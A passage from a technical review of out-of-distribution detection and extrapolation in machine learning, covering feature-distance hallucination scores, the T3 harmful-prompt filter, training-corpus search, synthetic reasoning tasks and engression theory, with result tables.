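| Perplexity of the summary | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.638 | 63% |

Averaged features are good enough to recognise Reddit posts and chat dialogues, which plainly differ from news. AP-OOD helps most with news from other publishers. For CNN and the Daily Mail, its FPR95 was 13%, compared with 92% for averaged features. The test doesn't show which tokens distinguish the publishers, and they could reflect differences in format that have little effect on the quality of the summary.

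The improvement was much smaller for translation. Hofmann and colleagues trained a model on English–French sentence pairs and tested it on eight other collections, including legal, medical and religious texts. Averaging the features of the English input gave a mean AUROC of 0.710, and AP-OOD gave 0.748 with the same features and 0.774 with those of the translation. Perplexity did comparatively well here, with 0.723. They explain that a sentence has few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so uncertainty about a translation is more likely to indicate an unfamiliar input than uncertainty about a summary.

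Computing AP-OOD takes longer than computing the Mahalanobis distance, but much less time than running the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input.

### Detecting false statements by feature distance

For a general-purpose language model, even the mean of the training features is impractical to compute. It would require running the model over its whole training text, and a sample could easily be biased. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, replace this mean with a point computed from the model's own weights. They aim to detect hallucinations, which they define as incorrect responses.

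They treat the choice of each token as a classification, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. The model's output layer multiplies the features z by a weight vector w_c for each token c and adds a constant b_c, which gives the token's logit. The substitute for the mean is the point where the logits are as nearly equal as possible, so that the output layer favours no token. With the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, this point is

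μ = −(W′PW)⁺W′Pb

where P subtracts the average over the vocabulary and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse doesn't. The Llama model in their tests has no constants in its output layer, so μ is simply the origin.

They adapted two scores from image classification. NCI measures how closely z − μ points in the direction of the most likely token's weight vector, multiplied by the length of that vector. The other score, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move for a different token c to overtake the most likely token ĉ:

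D_c = |(w_ĉ − w_c)′z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

It divides this distance by the length of z − μ and averages the result over the k most likely alternatives. Each score is then averaged over the tokens in the response. High values mean certainty, so the extrapolation score is the negative of either one.

For example, suppose two tokens have weight vectors (1,0) and (0,1) and no constants. Features of (3,1) are 1.41 from the boundary between the tokens and 3.16 from the origin, a ratio of 0.45. Features of (2, 1.8) have a ratio of only 0.05, so the choice of token is less certain. Doubling (3,1) to (6,2) leaves the ratio at 0.45. Without constants, both scores therefore depend only on the direction of the features.

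The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect answers to commonsense questions (CSQA) and mathematical problems (GSM8K and AQuA). SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several answers to the same question. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues used training questions to choose k for each task.

| Score | Llama 3B, CSQA | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3B, AQuA | Qwen 7B, CSQA | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, AQuA |
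|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The scores outperform perplexity in every column, and they add less than one millisecond to the 32 milliseconds the Llama model takes per token. However, an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 still leaves many errors undetected. The advantage over perplexity can also shrink when answers are a few tokens long.

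On CSQA, NCI had a higher AUROC with the origin as a substitute for the training mean (0.661) than with a mean estimated from the features of the CSQA training questions (0.628). This doesn't show that the origin is close to the mean of Llama's full training text, because nobody has computed that mean.

These scores use no reference texts. They measure the features' distance from a point or boundary where the model is undecided, not from the training data. An unfamiliar prompt could still produce features that clearly favour one token. The tests also label answers as right or wrong, so they don't show whether the scores can recognise unfamiliar prompts.

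### Modelling acceptable prompts

A developer who doesn't have the training text can choose a reference set to suit the purpose. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions. Their method, T3, flags prompts that differ from these as possibly harmful, and never trains on harmful examples. Its features come from three separate networks that turn sentences into lists of numbers, so the score doesn't depend on the training data of the language model that T3 protects.

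For each of the three networks, T3 computes four measures from nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around each harmless prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the harmless prompts. The first two measures are whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside. In the eight-point example with k = 1, every ball has a radius of 1. The gap point is in none of them, and the edge point is just within one. For the other two measures, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts being tested, and checks how many harmless prompts fall inside. The result for one prompt can therefore depend on which others are tested with it.

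T3 then fits a density model to the twelve measures, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the harmless examples.

The next table gives false alarm rates for the version with the support vector machine. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The last column gives the best result on each test among the other methods, which include commercial filters and models trained to detect harmful text.

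| Test | Harmful examples | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OffensEval | Offensive language | 2% | 52% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4% | 11% |
| HatEval | Hate speech | 4% | 26% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 17% | 51% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments | 17% | 14% |
| HASOC | Hate speech | 19% | 41% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 17% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | Attempts to bypass safeguards | 45% | 67% |
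| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 59% | 36% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 68% | 71% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests | 88% | 73% |
| XSTest | Harmful requests | 88% | 74% |

T3 had the lowest rate on eight of the twelve tests. The best competitor differs from test to test, and a user would have to pick one in advance. Several of the hate speech sets consist of Twitter posts, whereas the harmless prompts are instructions to an assistant, so T3 may partly be separating posts from instructions. It usually does much worse when the harmful examples are also instructions, as the difference between the upper and lower halves of the table shows.

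The same doubt applies to T3's results on specialised subjects. It had an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting policy violations involving computer code, but the harmless prompts in that test came from the general collections. A fairer test would include harmless prompts about code, since those might also look unusual. On OR-Bench, which tests whether filters reject harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, T3 had a false alarm rate of 25%, or 22% with the mixture of Gaussians, compared with 15% for one version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

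T3 can also check a response while the model is writing it. Checking every 20 tokens added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

### Searching an open training corpus

When developers publish the training text, researchers can search it directly. OLMoTrace finds word sequences in an OLMo model's response that appear verbatim in the model's training data, including the fine-tuning examples.

The search relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match starting at a given token, OLMoTrace looks up where the rest of the response would belong in this sorted list. The entry immediately before or after that place shares the most opening words with the response text. In a list of 4.6 trillion positions, a binary search needs about 42 comparisons. The program repeats this for each token in the response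 and discards matches contained in longer ones. It then keeps the matches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, given how common each word is.

OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds to find matching training documents for responses averaging 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. It displays these documents and doesn't compute an extrapolation score, but the share of a text without long matches could serve as one. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the response.

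Exact matching can make a slightly altered copy look new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches, which many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Merging matches can also make new text look copied. OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches for display, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged sequence may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus.

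In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts of word sequences can predict errors. They searched 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for sequences of up to five tokens from each question, and averaged the counts. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, rarer sequences were associated with more errors, but the averages predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. Adding the counts to this probability raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set and from 58.8% to 72.7% on the other, though results on the second set varied widely between repeated runs.

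One of their examples shows a weakness of average counts. The question is which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. Of five three-token sequences from this question, the one that spells "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times, while "21, 1848" occurs fewer than 5,000 times. The "Manifesto" sequence accounts for 94% of the total, so the average is a poor measure of whether the training text covers the rest of the question.

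To recognise paraphrases, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead of words. They define the novelty of an output y as

N(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all documents d in the training corpus

where φ is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. This is nearest-neighbour distance, with the full pretraining text as the reference set. They applied it to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They divided the text into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens, which produced about 20 terabytes of data and search indexes. For each output, the program retrieves the 100 nearest pieces and compares them with the output more closely. It then divides the similarity by the typical value for human writing that was not in the training data, so a result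 of 1 means that the output is as similar to the corpus as that writing is.

Text that the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the corpus than text that continued a human document. The larger SmolLM2 models also wrote text closer to the corpus than the smaller ones did. These results concern the models' outputs, but the same distance could be computed for a prompt.

A similar search can reveal that the training data already contains questions from a supposedly new test, or close matches to them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared test questions with the training text of Olmo 3, including a sample of its pretraining data. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found many exact duplicates. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type, so a small distance between texts doesn't mean they are equally difficult.

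### Training small models on known tasks

Researchers can also know the training data exactly by creating it themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write out the intermediate step as well as the answer.

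The distance of the test puzzles from the training data varies in four stages. The table gives the share of responses that were completely correct and the edit distance, which measures how much a response differs from the correct one.

| Test puzzles | Correct | Edit distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
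| One familiar operation and one new | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only a new operation | 0% | 0.30 |

The edit distance rose steadily, but the models lost nearly all their accuracy at the first step, where every part of the puzzle was familiar. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. The models learned the new kind of data quickly after fine-tuning on a very small amount of it, about 0.015%.

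Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the test error, based on the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same puzzle. If B is the largest possible loss, the limit is the training error plus 2B times the distance, plus a term that shrinks with more training data. The distance is 1 in all three unfamiliar stages, so the limit is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the theorem can't explain the differences between the stages.

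A puzzle can also be unfamiliar without being harder to answer. For example, models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the other order, which gives the same result. They got every answer right but always wrote the wrong intermediate step.

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar fragility in pretrained models. They fine-tuned three models on puzzles where the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They trained on small grids and tested on large ones, or the reverse, which changed the distance but not the rules. Accuracy fell sharply. The reference set here is the fine-tuning puzzles, since the models' pretraining text may have contained other grids.

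The letter puzzles used at most three combinations of operations in training, and a wider range of tasks can produce a different result. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each task is a vector w of ten weights, scaled to length 1. The prompt contains up to 50 inputs x with their answers w′x, and the model must predict the answer for the last input.

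Goddard and colleagues measured the distance between two tasks as the angle between their weight vectors. They drew the training tasks from all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed central direction, and tested the models on tasks in five-degree bands out to the opposite direction, at 180°. When the training tasks extended less than about 120° from the centre, the models did well only on tasks inside that range. When the training tasks extended further, the models did about equally well on all tasks, including those up to 60° from the nearest training task. With noise in the answers, this change occurred at about 135°.

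The training data leaves out fewer tasks than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are close to 90° from any given one, so tasks within 120° of the centre make up about 94% of all possible tasks, and those within 135° about 99%. The models learned to extrapolate only after training on nearly the whole range.

In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found that adding variety to the training tasks can either reduce or increase the error, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. They derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear tasks like these, and from it a measure of that match. The measure also predicted the errors of more realistic transformers.

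## What a distance implies about possible error

The correlations that earlier sections report between scores and errors are averages over particular data sets, so they don't limit the error on any single input. A limit requires an assumption about the function the model is trained to approximate. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines a quantity that shows what limit, if any, follows from a given assumption.

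They start from a class of allowed functions and the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance d is

U(d) = the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|

over all inputs x within d of the support, and all pairs of functions f and g in the class that are equal everywhere on the support.

Suppose the true function f and the model g both belong to the class, and g matches f perfectly on the support. Then the model's error at distance d is at most U(d). U(d) does not account for noise or the limited size of the training set, so it measures the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data.

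### Three classes of functions

Take the class of all functions whose slope is at most L, which is the Lipschitz condition from King and Zeng's theorem. The limit follows by the same argument. If x is at distance d from the support and s is the nearest point of the support, the two functions are equal at s and each changes by at most Ld between s and x, so

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)| ≤ 2Ld

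No smaller limit holds for the whole class, because the functions L × (distance to the support) and −L × (distance to the support) are both zero on the support and differ by exactly 2Ld at x.

If we treat the eight training points as the support, the gap point is 5.66 away and the edge point is 1 away. The limits are therefore about 11.3L and 2L.

For linear functions, the uncertainty is zero at every distance once the data span the space. In two dimensions, three training points that don't lie on one line determine a flat surface, so two linear functions that agree on the eight points agree everywhere. If all the training points lay on the diagonal, they would not determine the slope across it, so the uncertainty would be infinite at every point off the diagonal.

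If a function is known only to be monotone, for example never decreasing as an input variable increases, its uncertainty is infinite at any distance above zero. Suppose the training inputs go up to 2. One function equals x everywhere, and another equals x up to 2 and then rises with a slope of 1 + c. Both are increasing, and at distance d beyond 2 they differ by cd, which has no upper limit because c can be any positive number.

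| Class of functions | Gap point (5,5) | Edge point (0,2) | (17,17) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at most L | 11.3L | 2L | 19.8L |
| Never decreasing in either variable | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The same distance can therefore be harmless for one class of models and unlimited in its effect for another.

These are worst cases over all possible training responses, and knowing the actual responses can narrow them. A never-decreasing function's value at the gap point must lie between its values at (1,1) and (9,9). Its value at the edge point must lie between its values at (0,1) and (9,9), a range at least as wide. Only the value at (17,17) still has no upper limit. With this class and known responses, the edge point is at least as uncertain as the gap point, although it is much closer to the training data.

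All these limits hold only if the true function belongs to the class. The linear fit to (x₁ − 5)² is wrong by 20.5 at the gap point, where the extrapolation uncertainty of linear functions is zero. A limit on the slope would have shown that a large error was possible. The true function has a slope of at most 10 when x₁ is between 0 and 10, and the linear fit is flat and off by 4.5 at the training points. The gap point is 5.66 from the nearest training point, so the error there is at most 4.5 + 10 × 5.66, or about 61.

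That limit is correct but three times the actual error, and computing it requires knowing L. The training data give only a lower bound on L. Here the steepest slope between any two training points is 9, but the true slope reaches 10 within the range of the data and 24 at (17,17).

### How engression uses noise in the input

Most regression models have the form Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added to the response. The data then contain information about g only at inputs in the support of the training data. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider Y = g(X + η), where g is nonlinear and the noise is added to its input. For example, the amount of a drug that a patient absorbs may differ from the recorded dose. A recorded input at the edge of the support can then produce a response equal to the value of g at a point outside it.

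The earlier example of the line 3x − 2.125 and the quadratic x² shows how this helps. Suppose that g is the quadratic, that the training inputs cover the range from 1 to 2, where the two nearly coincide, and that η is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. We can recover g beyond 2 in three steps:

1. The median of η is zero, so the median response at each input x is g(x). This gives the curve between 1 and 2.
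2. At x = 1, the 90th percentile of the responses is 3.24. The median curve reaches 3.24 at 1.8, so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.8.
3. At x = 2, the 90th percentile of the responses is 7.84, which must be g(2.8).

We now know g at 2.8 without having seen any input above 2. The line would give 6.275 there, so the data rule out the line. Other percentiles give the rest of the curve up to 3.

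The steps work only if g is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, because the largest responses must come from one end of the noise distribution. The noise must also have the same distribution at every input. Under these conditions and some technical ones, Shen and Meinshausen prove that unlimited data determine g exactly up to a distance η_max beyond the support. Here η_max is the largest possible value of the noise, so more noise allows the model to extrapolate further.

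For increasing functions with a slope of at most L, ordinary regression leaves an uncertainty of Ld about the median response. (This is half the earlier value because two increasing functions can't move in opposite directions.) With engression, the uncertainty is zero up to a distance of η_max and L(d − η_max) beyond it. The data determine high percentiles over a shorter range than the median. In the example, they determine the median response up to x = 3 but the 90th percentile only up to x = 2.2.

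A model that fits only the mean or the median would miss this information, so engression fits the whole distribution of responses. It trains a network G that takes the input and a random number ε and returns a simulated response. The loss is the average of

|Y − G(X, ε)| − ½ |G(X, ε) − G(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent. The first term is small when simulated responses are close to the observed one, and the second rewards variety among them. The average loss is lowest when the simulated and real responses have the same distribution.

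If the noise enters after g, engression's guarantee no longer holds. Shen and Meinshausen analysed this case for a quadratic function with only two distinct training inputs. They found that engression fits a straight line, which is a sensible fallback but not the true function.

They also tested engression on 590 combinations of real data set, variables and split, training on one end of a variable's range and testing on the other. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation. Engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 12% of cases, compared with 34% for linear regression, 41% for an ordinary network trained on squared error and 62% for a type of random forest. For almost every pair of variables, they predicted each from the other. The assumption about the noise can't hold in both directions unless the relationship is linear, so engression often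 did well without it.

Later results are more mixed. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, trained models on data where only one input variable changes at a time, then tested them on combinations of changes. Engression had a lower error than an ordinary network on all eight tasks that involved predicting how a model's settings affect its error rate. On two collections of drug combinations, its error was lower on one (1.48 compared with 2.52) and slightly higher on the other (0.86 compared with 0.81). In predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, its error was more than twice the ordinary network's. Šola and colleagues also note that the engression software doesn't enforce all the theory's assumptions, so the theory's guarantees don't automatically apply to a trained network.

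### Altered prompts for language models

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) extended extrapolation uncertainty to text. It measures the distance between two token sequences of equal length by a metric such as Hamming distance, the number of positions where the tokens differ. Two models that agree on every training sequence can still give different next-token probabilities on other sequences. The uncertainty at distance d is the largest such difference on any sequence within d of the training text, measured by total variation distance, which is at most 1.

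The method randomly alters the text before each prediction, both in training and in use, for example by inserting synonyms of some words. This alteration plays the same role as the noise inside g.

Cen and colleagues prove a limit on the uncertainty that holds for any language model and depends only on the alteration and the distance d. If the alteration has probability β of replacing each token with a random draw from a fixed distribution, the limit is 2(1 − β)d. The limit falls as β rises because two texts that differ in one token are harder to tell apart when that token is likely to be replaced.

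This limit is informative only when the alteration is severe. With β = 0.025, the limit for a single changed token is 1.95, but the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would require replacing 90% of the tokens, and the model would then lose most of the prompt.

A second theorem has a similar weakness. It gives zero uncertainty if, for every unfamiliar text, some training text produces the same distribution of altered versions. The model must then make the same prediction for both texts. Two such models will agree on the unfamiliar text, but they will be right only if both texts should have the same continuation.

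Cen and colleagues trained three small language models on Wikipedia articles and used Mauve to measure how similar their output was to human writing. A higher score means greater similarity. The experiments used a mild alteration, with an intensity setting of 0.025. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

| Test text | Ordinary training | With altered text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia, same collection | 0.74 | 0.89 |
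| Web pages | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The method improved the output on unfamiliar text, but the largest improvement was on familiar text, so better extrapolation can't be the whole explanation. The score for Reddit stories remained very low. Altering the text only in training or only in use produced no significant improvement. A simulation tested extrapolation more directly, using an artificial language in which each token depends only on the previous one. When the vocabulary was large, altering the text reduced the error in predicting what follows tokens that never appeared in training. None of these comparisons measured how the error changes with Hamming distance.

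### Predictions that drift towards a constant

What a trained network usually does can differ from the worst case over a class of functions. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs such as images move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant answer. This answer is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which is the average training response for a model trained on squared error and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

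They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on changed versions:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions
- ImageNet objects in sketches and other artistic styles
- product photographs of household objects, tested on clip art, art and ordinary photographs
- two collections with new subclasses of familiar classes
- skin images from patients in other countries
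- faces labelled by age, tested with blur
- Amazon reviews by other users

Kang and colleagues measured how far a test set was from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Their score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input comes from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant.

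The score applies to a whole data set, and a high score doesn't always indicate difficulty. Kang and colleagues note that a test set containing only one familiar kind of training image would score highly, although the network should handle it well. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest because the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to assign lower confidence to their mistakes, which could produce some of the drift.

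Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce features that match the network's weights poorly. These features shrink as they pass through the later layers, until the constants each layer adds determine most of the output. They observed this shrinking in several image classifiers and proved a related result for simplified networks.

Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the network, the features were larger and the predictions were further from the constant. Another network, which estimated age from faces, gave predictions that drifted as expected when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

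When the drift does occur, the average error should level off if the unfamiliar inputs have the same mix of correct answers as the training data. In regression, the mean squared error approaches the variance of the responses. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) approaches log 10, or about 2.3. A classifier that stayed confident while making mistakes could have a much larger loss.

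A constant prediction doesn't limit the error if the true response keeps changing. The linear fit to (x₁ − 5)² predicts the average training response everywhere, yet its error reaches 123.5 at (17,17). If several networks approach the same constant, a score based on their disagreement can also be misleading, because their predictions become more similar as the inputs become less like the training data.

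*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that predictions outside the training data can either drift to a constant or diverge, depending on the setting. Drift to a constant is more likely in networks with many input variables, normalisation layers or bounded outputs, while other networks continue the last straight piece of the function they learned. Shen and Meinshausen's simulations with a single input variable fit this account, since the predictions of ordinary networks spread widely outside the training range. *Exactness at Inference* argues that the constant is more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middle value than an extreme one.

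Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a model more cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class earns an average of −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours declining. As the images became less familiar, the network declined more often and outscored an ordinary classifier, which almost never declined, by a growing margin.
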